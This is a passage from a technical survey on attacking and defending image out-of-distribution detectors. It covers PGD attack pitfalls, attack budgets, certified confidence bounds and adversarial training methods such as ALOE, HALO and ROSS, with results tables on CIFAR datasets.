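Even with the right loss, PGD can't move an image whose gradient is exactly zero. Bitterwolf and colleagues had this problem with their GOOD classifiers, which they had trained to keep confidence low everywhere near an outlier. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, their 500-step Auto-PGD attack very often got stuck despite five random restarts, because a random start of that size tended to put the image in a region where the gradient was zero.

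Gradients are more likely to vanish around OOD images than around ID images. A classifier that separates its classes well is unlikely to be completely flat around an ID image. Around an OOD image, a whole layer of units may receive negative inputs and output zero, and training that rewards flat outputs makes this more likely. Such training ought to be the best defence, but it is therefore also the most likely to disable a gradient attack by accident.

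Bitterwolf and colleagues first reduced the random start to at most 0.01. Most of the OOD images still had zero gradients, so they added a second attack with a different starting image. It raises the contrast as far as the budget ε allows:

- a pixel value above 1 − ε becomes 1;
- any other pixel value falls by ε, but not below 0.

With ε = 0.3, pixel values of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 become 1, 0.3 and 0. In their experience, these high-contrast images were more likely to have usable gradients. They ran 200 steps of PGD from these images, with momentum and an initial step size of 0.1. If a step failed to raise the confidence, the attack undid it and halved the step size, since a single large step could otherwise put the image back in a flat region. After a successful step, it increased the step size by 10%.

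They also started attacks from the best images found against every other model, since an image that raises one classifier's confidence may lie outside the flat region of another. For each OOD image, they kept the highest confidence that any attack reached. Starting from other models' images made the most difference for CEDA. Outlier exposure did not show the same effect, although its training objective is very similar, so an evaluator can't reliably predict from the training method which classifiers will need the extra attacks.

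### Budgets and attacked groups

A defence can also look strong because the test was easy. The published experiments on ALOE allowed changes of only 1/255, and those on ATOM attacked only OOD images. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained the earlier defences with a budget of 8/255 and then attacked them with the same budget, first on one group of images and then on both. The table shows AUROCs for a selection of their CIFAR-10 detectors. ViT is a vision transformer with no defence, and OpenGAN is a discriminator trained against a generator but not on attacked images.

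| Detector | No attack | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, Mahalanobis | 99.5 | 13.6 | 49.5 | 0.0 |
| OpenGAN on features | 97.1 | 47.3 | 42.5 | 26.6 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 82.7 | 54.4 | 55.4 | 25.1 |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3 | 66.4 | 53.8 | 28.7 |
| HAT, OpenMax | 82.1 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 41.5 |
| ATOM | 98.3 | 15.6 | 44.7 | 6.7 |
| ATD | 94.3 | 83.7 | 86.2 | 69.3 |

According to the ATD paper's abstract, almost all earlier defences do worse than random detection. This holds when the attacker perturbs both in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) images. In the paper's main comparison, all 26 combinations of model and score other than ATD then fell below 50%, so a detector that flagged every image would have beaten them. The claim is too strong when only one group is attacked, because nine of the 26 stayed above 50% under the ID→OOD attack and twelve did under the OOD→ID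 attack.

ATD was attacked with 100 steps of PGD, and the 26 other detectors with only ten. The weaker attack favours the others, so it can't explain ATD's lead, though their true figures may be even lower. A test at 8/255 also doesn't refute a claim about robustness at 1/255. Azizmalayeri and colleagues argue that 8/255 is the better test, because a change of that size leaves the picture's content intact and an attacker has no reason to stop at 1/255.

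Tests with the same attack budget can give very different results for the same detector. Under OOD→ID attacks at 8/255, ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 83.78% in its developers' strongest test, 44.7% in the test by Azizmalayeri and colleagues, and about 65% on average in the test by Lyons Keenan and colleagues. On CIFAR-100, the three figures were 82.32%, 72.8% and practically zero. At least part of the difference must come from the networks. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained ATOM in their own set-up, and its CIFAR-100 AUROC without an attack ranged from 47% to 81% across their five OOD sets. ATOM's developers had reported an average of 93.06% on theirs. The OOD sets also differ. Each AUROC applies to one trained network and particular images, so comparing AUROCs from different papers is a poor way to tell which attack was stronger.

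Attacking both ID and OOD inputs degrades detection more than attacking only one group because it narrows the gap between their scores from both sides, as in the two-pixel example. A simple model can roughly estimate the size of the effect.

Suppose the scores in each group follow a normal distribution, and each attack shifts every score in its group by the same amount. The AUROC is then Φ(d), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and d is the gap between the two group means divided by the standard deviation of the difference between two scores drawn at random, one from each group. Each attack subtracts a fixed amount from d, and attacking both groups subtracts the sum of the two amounts.

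HALO with the MSP score had an AUROC of 85.71% (d = 1.07) with CIFAR-100 as OOD data. The ID→OOD attack reduced it to 65.97% (d = 0.41) and the OOD→ID attack to 67.93% (d = 0.47). The two reductions in d add up to 1.26, so the model predicts d = −0.19 and an AUROC of about 42% when both groups are attacked, while Lyons Keenan and colleagues measured 45.48%. With house numbers as OOD data, the same calculation predicts about 52%, and they measured 57.52%. The model somewhat overestimates the damage, but it explains how two attacks that each leave a detector well above chance can together bring it down to chance or below.

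Whether an evaluator should require robustness to attacks on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images depends on who controls the inputs. Lyons Keenan and colleagues call the combined scenario "more speculative" because it requires an attacker who can tamper with both kinds of image. Evaluators who test only one kind should at least say which.

### Checking an attack by other means

Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked their own attack on HALO in several ways. In the step-count test described earlier, the AUROC with both groups attacked fell from 63.06% at five steps to 61.81% at 40 and 61.75% at 120, so more steps would apparently lower it little further. But this test can't detect a wrong loss or a flat region, because an attack with either problem also levels off, at an AUROC that is too high.

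They then tested HALO and ATD each on images made to attack the other. If images made for another model do more damage than images made for the model under test, the direct attack was probably failing, perhaps because the tested model's gradients were useless. They also ran Square Attack, which uses no gradients, for up to 1,000 iterations. It proposes random changes to the image and, in their version, keeps those that move the entropy in the direction the attack type requires. The table shows HALO's AUROC, in percent, with the MSP score.

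| OOD data | Attack | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | PGD on HALO | 65.97 | 67.93 | 45.48 |
| CIFAR-100 | images made for ATD | 78.28 | 78.34 | 69.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | Square Attack | 77.41 | 78.39 | 68.56 |
| house numbers | PGD on HALO | 78.57 | 81.66 | 57.52 |
| house numbers | images made for ATD | 90.61 | 90.40 | 83.52 |
| house numbers | Square Attack | 88.91 | 89.70 | 80.80 |

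PGD did the most damage in every column, which is good evidence that HALO's gradients are usable. The transfer test is weaker evidence than it looks because it changes the model and the score at the same time. The images for HALO targeted its softmax output, while those for ATD targeted its discriminator, so the transferred images may have done less damage because they were made to change a different score. Transferring images from a second HALO network, trained from a different random start and attacked through the same score, would separate the two effects.

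Square Attack still targets HALO's softmax output but doesn't need gradients, so it is the cleaner check for flat regions. It is still affected by any mismatch between entropy and the detection score, and a random search over thousands of pixel values may need far more than 1,000 tries, so its failure to beat PGD is only moderately reassuring. Beating PGD would have been strong evidence of a problem.

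Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran a similar transfer test on ATD with images made to attack seven other detectors. They used a single gradient step because such images tend to transfer better. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images were attacked, ATD's AUROC stayed between 86.5% and 92.8%, compared with 69.3% when the attack was computed on ATD itself. A transfer test is stricter when the source model resembles the target. Images made with the HAT classifier lowered ATD's AUROC the most, probably because ATD also uses a HAT network to extract its features.

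### Confidence bounds that hold for any attack

All of these checks can expose a weak attack, but none can rule out a stronger one. A certificate can do so by putting an upper limit on the MSP that any perturbation within the budget could produce. Bitterwolf and colleagues compute such a limit without searching for the perturbation.

Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with the interval that the budget allows. It then passes the lower and upper ends, l and u, through the network layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and biases b, let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The new ends are

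u′ = σ(W⁺u + W⁻l + b)

l′ = σ(W⁺l + W⁻u + b)

where σ is the activation function, which must never decrease. At the last layer, the same reasoning gives an upper limit d(k, j) on the difference between the logits of classes k and j, with d(k, k) = 0. The softmax probability of class k depends only on these differences, so

MSP ≤ maxₖ 1 / Σⱼ exp(−d(k, j))

The two-pixel classifier from earlier shows how this works. It has logits s and −s, where s = 3a − 2b, and its OOD input was (0.5, 0.6) with ε = 0.1. Pixel a can range from 0.4 to 0.6 and pixel b from 0.5 to 0.7, so s is at most 3 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.8 and at least −0.2. The logits therefore differ by at most 1.6 in favour of the first class and 0.4 in favour of the second, which limits the class probabilities to 0.832 and 0.599 respectively. No perturbation within ε can push the MSP above 0.832, and PGD reached exactly that value.

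In deeper networks the limit is usually too high, because the intervals ignore how units depend on each other. If two hidden units both equal a, their difference is always zero. Interval propagation tracks only the range of each unit, here 0.4 to 0.6, so it allows a difference of up to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, and for an ordinary network the final limit is too high to be useful.

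Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore train the network to make the limit small. Their GOOD training adds a loss on outliers, log(B²/2 + 1), to the usual classification loss, where B is the largest of the d(k, j). GOOD₁₀₀ applies the full budget to every outlier. GOOD₈₀ applies it only to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest worst-case loss, and sets ε to zero for the rest, some of which show objects from the ID classes. For one photograph of a chimpanzee, GOOD₈₀ guarantees that a CIFAR-10 classifier's confidence, which can't be lower than 10% with ten classes, stays below 22.7% for every change of up to 0.01 per pixel value.

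The next table uses CIFAR-10 as ID data, CIFAR-100 as OOD data and a budget of 0.01. The guaranteed AUROC compares the confidence on unmodified ID images with the upper limit on the confidence for each OOD image. ACET trains on attacked outliers.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 90.1 | 84.3 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| outlier exposure | 90.7 | 92.4 | 11.0 | 0.0 |
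| ACET | 89.3 | 90.7 | 74.5 | 0.0 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 90.1 | 85.6 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 90.1 | 70.0 | 54.7 | 54.2 |

The AUROC under the best possible attack lies between the last two columns, apart from sampling error, since the attacks used only 1,000 images per dataset. For GOOD₁₀₀ the gap is half a point, so a better attack could barely lower its AUROC. ACET may be the most robust of the five, but its gap of 74.5 points is too wide to tell from the attack and the certificate. GOOD₈₀'s guaranteed AUROC of 42.3% exceeds the 11.0% that outlier exposure kept under attack, so GOOD₈₀ is more robust to OOD→ID attacks at this budget, even if stronger attacks are found later.

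A certificate can also show how much uncertainty an attack leaves about a detector's worst-case performance. On a digit classifier with letters as OOD data, GOOD₁₀₀ had an AUROC of 99.0% without an attack and 53.8% under all the attacks described above, but the guaranteed lower bound was only 3.3%, so the worst-case AUROC could be anywhere from 3.3% to 53.8%.

In the table, accuracy barely drops, but detection without an attack gets worse. Compared with outlier exposure, AUROC is 6.8 points lower for GOOD₈₀ and 22.4 points lower for GOOD₁₀₀. Adding the full loss at once also made the network collapse to uniform outputs, so Bitterwolf and colleagues started from a trained CEDA model. They then trained for 900 epochs, gradually raising the budget over about the first 200 and the weight of the loss over about the first 300. The budget of 0.01 is only about 2.6/255. The certificate is an upper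 bound on confidence, so it covers OOD→ID attacks on MSP but not ID→OOD attacks. A different score would need its own bound.

### An evaluation procedure

For most detectors no useful certificate exists, and the evaluator has to rely on attacks. The failures above suggest the following order of work.

1. Decide which error counts, which group of images the attacker controls and how large the budget is. Report the AUROC without an attack next to every attacked figure, along with results for ID→OOD, OOD→ID and both.
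2. Write the detection score as one function from pixels to a number, including any preprocessing, and attack that function. Add one or two surrogate losses in case the score has poor gradients. Confirm on a few images that the score moves in the intended direction.
3. Count the images whose gradient is zero at the start. If there are many, use smaller random starts, high-contrast starts and images that worked against other models.
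4. Double the number of steps until the result stops changing, then add restarts.
5. Run a gradient-free attack on the same score, and transfer images from a similar network that uses the same score. If either does more damage than PGD on any sizeable group of images, go back to the loss and the starting points.
6. Raise the budget well beyond the one of interest. An OOD→ID attack whose success levels off early is failing as an optimiser, as probably happened with the confidence-calibrated classifier described earlier.
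7. For each image, keep the most damaging score from any attack and any step, and compute the AUROC and FPR95 from those scores. Taking the lowest AUROC among separate attacks is weaker, because different attacks succeed on different images.
8. Spend the same effort on every detector in a comparison, with a loss matched to each one. If a certificate is available, report it too, and treat any attack result that exceeds the certified limit as a bug in the code.

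## Training a detector against one attack type or both

A defender can run the attack during training and teach the classifier to resist it. Each training update has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of ID images and a batch of auxiliary outliers.
2. With the weights fixed, use PGD to find perturbations δ that raise a chosen loss.
3. With δ fixed, change the weights to lower that loss.

Training therefore looks for the weights that minimize the maximum loss over δ. Ten PGD steps add ten gradient computations to every weight update, so training takes roughly eleven times as long. The main choices are which images to attack and which loss PGD should increase.

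### Attacking the outliers, or both groups

ACET attacks only the outliers. With C(x) as the cross-entropy to uniform and λ as a weight, Lyons Keenan and colleagues write its objective as

average over ID pairs (x, y) of −log p(y | x) + λ · average over outliers x′ of max_δ C(x′ + δ)

The inner maximisation looks for the perturbation that makes the output on an outlier least uniform, which is an OOD→ID attack. ALOE and RATIO attack the ID images as well:

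average over ID pairs (x, y) of max_δ [−log p(y | x + δ)] + λ · average over outliers x′ of max_δ C(x′ + δ)

ALOE limits the change to each pixel value, while RATIO limits the Euclidean length of δ. The objectives are otherwise the same.

The first maximisation is an ordinary attack on the classifier rather than an ID→OOD attack. It is a poor test of an MSP detector, but training against it protects one. The MSP is never smaller than the probability of the correct class, so if the worst classification loss within the budget is L, the MSP is at least exp(−L). For example, if L is 0.5, the MSP stays above 0.606. With ten classes, the bound is useless once L reaches 2.303, because the MSP is always at least 0.1. PGD only estimates L, so the resulting bound is not a certificate.

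Chen and colleagues compared ALOE with two partial versions. ADV uses adversarial training on ID images alone, and AOE adds unmodified outliers to that training. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results in percent, with both ID and OOD images attacked at test time within a budget of 1/255.

| Training | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attack | FPR95, attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| outlier exposure | 98.54 | 25.13 | 99.99 |
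| ADV | 87.23 | 66.73 | 98.44 |
| AOE | 97.76 | 78.39 | 88.91 |
| ALOE | 98.34 | 91.26 | 53.99 |

Attacking the ID images during training accounts for most of the improvement over outlier exposure, and attacking the outliers too adds another 13 points of AUROC. At this perturbation budget, ALOE classified 93.89% of unmodified images correctly, only slightly below the 94.08% for ordinary training. But it accepted more than half of the attacked OOD images, and on CIFAR-100 its AUROC under attack was only 61.20%.

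### HALO's objective

ALOE trains on the attacked images alone. HALO keeps the clean image in the loss and adds a penalty for how much a perturbation changes the output, an idea it takes from TRADES, a method for training robust classifiers. Writing p(x) for the softmax output and U for the uniform distribution, the two losses are

ID loss = −log p(y | x) + β · max_δ KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) − γ · log p(ỹ | x̃)

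outlier loss = KL(p(x′) ‖ U) + β · max_δ KL(p(x′) ‖ p(x′ + δ))

The total loss is the average ID loss plus η times the average outlier loss. Lyons Keenan and colleagues normally use η = 2, β = 3 and γ = 0.5.

They derive this by replacing the classifier in the TRADES argument with a detector that thresholds entropy. The argument leads to a penalty on changes in the detection score, but they penalise changes in the whole output because that also worked well. The two penalties can differ a lot. For example, the outputs (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have the same entropy, but the KL divergence between them is 1.76. Penalising this change is useful for the classifier because the predicted label has changed.

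Both inner maximisations use the same formula, so neither specifies an attack type. At δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient there is zero and PGD needs a random start. Its later steps depend on the clean output. If the clean output on an outlier is uniform, the divergence equals C(x′ + δ) − log K, and PGD takes the same steps as the OOD→ID attack in ACET and ALOE.

When PGD maximises the KL divergence on ID images with a large enough perturbation budget, it pushes the output towards a confident wrong class, as a classifier attack does. Lyons Keenan and colleagues say that the maximisation effectively becomes an ID→OOD attack as the clean outputs become more peaked, which isn't quite right. If the clean output is (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the divergence is 0.99 when a perturbation makes the output uniform, but 4.45 when it changes the output to (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). Training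 against this attack still helps the detector, because the MSP can change by at most √(KL/2). A worst-case divergence of 0.02 therefore limits the change in MSP to 0.1 in either direction.

The last ID term uses the helper example x̃ = x + 2δ. Its label ỹ is the class that an ordinary, non-robust classifier gives to x + δ. If δ makes that classifier label a cat as a dog, HALO is trained to label x + 2δ as a dog. Adversarial training tends to keep the predicted label fixed well beyond the perturbation budget, which lowers accuracy on unmodified images. The helper term counteracts this. Since accurate classifiers tend to make better detectors, Lyons Keenan and colleagues expected the term to improve detection too.

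### A two-dimensional experiment

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a small network on points in a plane to test whether attacking one group during training is enough. Each class fills a square, and the outliers fill two other squares.

| Data | Horizontal range | Vertical range |
|---|---|---|
| class 0 | 0 to 3 | 1.5 to 4.5 |
| class 1 | −3 to 0 | −4.5 to −1.5 |
| outliers, upper left | −7 to −4 | 4 to 7 |
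| outliers, lower right | 4 to 7 | −7 to −4 |

An attacker can change each coordinate by up to 1.5, which isn't enough to move an ID point and an outlier to the same place. A detector can therefore, in principle, resist both attack types. All four versions of the network used outlier exposure and differed only in which KL penalties they added. The detector flagged points with an MSP below 0.9.

| KL penalty on | ID→OOD attacks | OOD→ID attacks |
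|---|---|---|
| neither group | some succeed | some succeed |
| ID points | fail | some succeed |
| outliers | some succeed | fail |
| both groups | fail | fail |

The penalty on ID points controls the network's output only near the ID squares, so the network can still become confident just outside the outlier squares. Similarly, the penalty on outliers does not prevent low confidence just outside the ID squares.

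The fourth network can only be nearly perfect, although Lyons Keenan and colleagues describe it as perfect. Attacked points from the two classes can meet on the horizontal axis. The MSP must pass through 0.5 where the prediction changes from one class to the other there, so the detector has to reject a thin strip that some ID points can reach.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The results on photographs only partly match those of the toy experiment. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, with each method. They used ten-step attacks in training and 40-step attacks in testing, both with a budget of 8/255. The next table gives AUROCs in percent with CIFAR-100 as the OOD data.

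| Method | Attacked in training | No attack | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outlier exposure | nothing | 90.63 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| ATOM | outliers | 91.39 | 3.33 | 49.76 | 0.11 |
| TRADES | ID images | 71.74 | 57.33 | 58.60 | 44.45 |
| ALOE | both | 73.78 | 50.80 | 53.70 | 31.93 |
| ATD | both | 80.11 | 53.64 | 60.49 | 34.95 |
| HALO | both | 83.44 | 66.86 | 67.51 | 48.85 |

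ATOM behaves like the toy network trained with a penalty on outliers alone. It keeps some resistance to OOD→ID attacks and has almost none to ID→OOD attacks. TRADES doesn't fit the pattern. It is trained without outliers, yet its AUROC falls by 13.1 points under the OOD→ID attack and 14.4 points under the ID→OOD attack. Adversarial training on photographs may make the whole network less sensitive to small pixel changes, whereas the toy network could be flat in one place and steep in another. The toy result shows that robustness to one attack type need not bring robustness to the other. On real images, this effect seems to be strongest when only the outliers are attacked during training.

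TRADES is still far from robust to OOD→ID attacks. According to *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), classifiers that resist perturbations of ID images are generally still susceptible to perturbed OOD images, especially ones that resemble the training data.

HALO has the highest AUROC in every attacked column, but when the attacker perturbs both groups, its AUROC falls just below chance and its FPR95 rises to 84.03%, from 57.33% without an attack. CIFAR-100 is the hardest of the six OOD sets. HALO's best AUROC with both groups attacked is 77.10%, on handwritten digits. ATD reaches 95.46% on the digits, but Lyons Keenan and colleagues suspect that it overfits to this simple dataset.

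A second experiment shows which parts of HALO matter. Its results are averaged over three training runs and all six OOD sets, and the weights were chosen so that every method has similar classification accuracy under attack. HAT is TRADES with the helper term.

| Method | Accuracy, no attack | AUROC, no attack | ID→OOD | OOD→ID | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 80.57 | 71.94 | 57.61 | 60.76 | 46.26 |
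| HAT | 83.64 | 76.34 | 58.17 | 62.58 | 43.73 |
| HALO without the helper term | 83.40 | 90.21 | 75.73 | 77.88 | 58.83 |
| HALO | 84.22 | 92.04 | 77.62 | 80.17 | 60.41 |

Most of the gain comes from training on outliers, and the helper term adds about two points. A similar helper term for the outliers lowered the AUROC with both groups attacked to 51.13%. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest that weakening the protection just outside the budget is risky for outliers, because the OOD images at test time may look quite different from those in training.

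The experiment has no version of HALO that attacks only one group, so it can't show how much each KL penalty contributes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues did vary the two weights separately. Under ID→OOD attacks, the AUROC was 77.99% with the setting that favoured ID images and 77.60% with the setting that favoured outliers. Under OOD→ID attacks, it was 80.42% and 80.73% respectively. They present this as a way to tailor HALO to an application, but differences of 0.3 or 0.4 points would hardly matter in practice.

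### The cost on unmodified images

With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, HALO's AUROC without an attack is 7.2 points below that of outlier exposure. The average over all six OOD sets is 91.1% for HALO, 96.6% for outlier exposure and 76.5% for ALOE. ALOE loses much more AUROC here than the tiny amount Chen and colleagues measured, probably in large part because the perturbation budget used in training is eight times larger. The networks, outliers and test images also differ.

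HALO's classification accuracy is about 84%, compared with 94% for the ordinary DenseNet in the ALOE tests. A smaller β recovers some accuracy and detection on unmodified images but weakens the detector against attacks that perturb both in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. A defender who expects no attacker would do better with plain outlier exposure.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained a similar network for 400 epochs instead of 50, adding 500,000 images labelled by another classifier. HALO's average AUROC without an attack rose from 91.1% to 93.3%, but its average with both groups attacked fell from 61.8% to 60.8%. Training on one GPU took about 23 hours instead of 75 minutes.

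### Harder training sets

With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, no method reaches an AUROC of 34% on any of the five OOD sets when the attacker perturbs both ID and OOD inputs. HALO also loses its lead under this combined attack, with TRADES beating it on four of the five sets. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, HALO's AUROC falls from 68.17% without an attack to 24.05% under the combined attack, while TRADES falls from 65.31% to 31.87%.

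The number of classes explains little of this. Lyons Keenan and colleagues trained HALO on the first 25, 50 and 75 classes of CIFAR-100. With CIFAR-10 as the OOD data and both groups attacked, the AUROC was 30.68% for 25 classes, still far below HALO's score when trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. Each class always had 500 training images, a tenth of the number in CIFAR-10, so a shortage of images per class could be part of the cause.

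HALO was also the most robust of the three methods on traffic signs. With the 43 classes of German signs as ID data and textures as OOD data, its AUROC was 99.75% without an attack and 94.25% when both ID and OOD images were attacked at 8/255. Under the same attack, ATD fell to 81.00% and TRADES to 59.52%. Signs look much alike within a class and nothing like textures, so this task is far easier than telling CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10. The result is encouraging for the self-driving example, but it comes from a single OOD set, and a mailbox looks more like a stop sign than a texture does.

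On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes of more varied photographs, Lyons Keenan and colleagues reduced the budget to 2/255. HALO's AUROC with both groups attacked was still only 33.35% to 44.24%. Better outliers might help. Lyons Keenan and colleagues mention RODEO (2024), which uses pretrained image-text models to add to the auxiliary outliers, but didn't include it in their comparison.

### Defences that need no retraining

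Some defences change only how the detector computes its score, so they also work with a classifier that someone else has trained. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, introduced PRO, which runs a small ID→OOD attack on every test image. With step size s and x₀ as the original image, it computes

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − s · sign(∇S(xₖ))

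for a few steps and takes the lowest score found, the smallest of S(x₀), …, S(x_N). The method relies on OOD scores falling further than ID scores under the same perturbation. ODIN's opposite approach, raising every score, can backfire on OOD images that resemble the training data, because it makes the classifier still more confident in them.

On ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, PRO lowered the average FPR95 of MSP from 37.21% to 31.38% but raised the AUROC only from 89.83% to 90.06%. It helped more on a classifier chosen for its robustness to common image corruptions, where it raised the AUROC of GEN from 92.14% to 95.00%. On ImageNet the benefit mostly disappeared because the ID scores also fell substantially.

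Chen, Yeh and colleagues argue that adversarial training should help PRO because exp(−L) bounds how far the MSP of an ID image can fall. But they tested PRO only on unattacked images, so its name and its use of perturbations are not evidence of robustness.

An OOD→ID attacker who knows about PRO would have to raise the lowest score that PRO finds. At each step, the attacker can run PRO, compute the gradient at the image with the lowest score, and use it to update the original image. PRO changes the image very little. For MSP on CIFAR-10, an example setting is three steps of 0.0003 on normalised images, or about 0.06/255 in total if a channel's standard deviation is 0.25. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can change each pixel value by more than 100 times as much. An ID→OOD attack lowers the score, and PRO then lowers it further.

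ROSS, from *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, aims to resist both attack types. According to its developers, PRO and ODIN each defend against one and remain vulnerable to the other. ROSS adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, scores every noisy copy, and computes two numbers: the median score m, and the median absolute deviation d, which is the median distance of the scores from m. ID images should have a high m and a low d. The final score is

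S_ROSS = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/d)

where t is the value of m that 95% of held-out ID images exceed, and λ here sets the size of a bonus for stable scores. Suppose t = 0.6 and λ = 0.1:

| Median m | Deviation d | S_ROSS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.02 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

The bonus separates the first two images, which have the same median. The third gets no bonus, because some OOD images have scores that are stable but low.

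By the formula, S_ROSS is at least t exactly when m is at least t, so if the detector uses t as its threshold, the bonus changes no decisions and only the smoothing protects the detector. The bonus can still improve the AUROC or the decisions at a stricter threshold.

Smoothing also lowers AUROC on unmodified images, and adding more noise lowers it further while giving more protection against attacks. With GEN as the base score and CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the median alone averaged 83.73% AUROC on unmodified images across six OOD sets. Chen, Yeh and colleagues measured 90.30% for GEN without smoothing on the same sets, although the classifiers may not have been identical.

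ROSS's developers tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with PGD attacks that raise or lower the score, and report a lead of up to 40 AUROC points over earlier methods. They attribute its robustness partly to computing no gradients, but an attacker who knows the defence can still compute them. The attacker draws fresh noise at every step, averages the gradients of the base score over the noisy copies, and follows the sign of the average. If the detector's threshold is t, the attacker needs to move only the median, not the deviation. The reported lead is therefore good evidence only if the PGD attack optimised the smoothed score.
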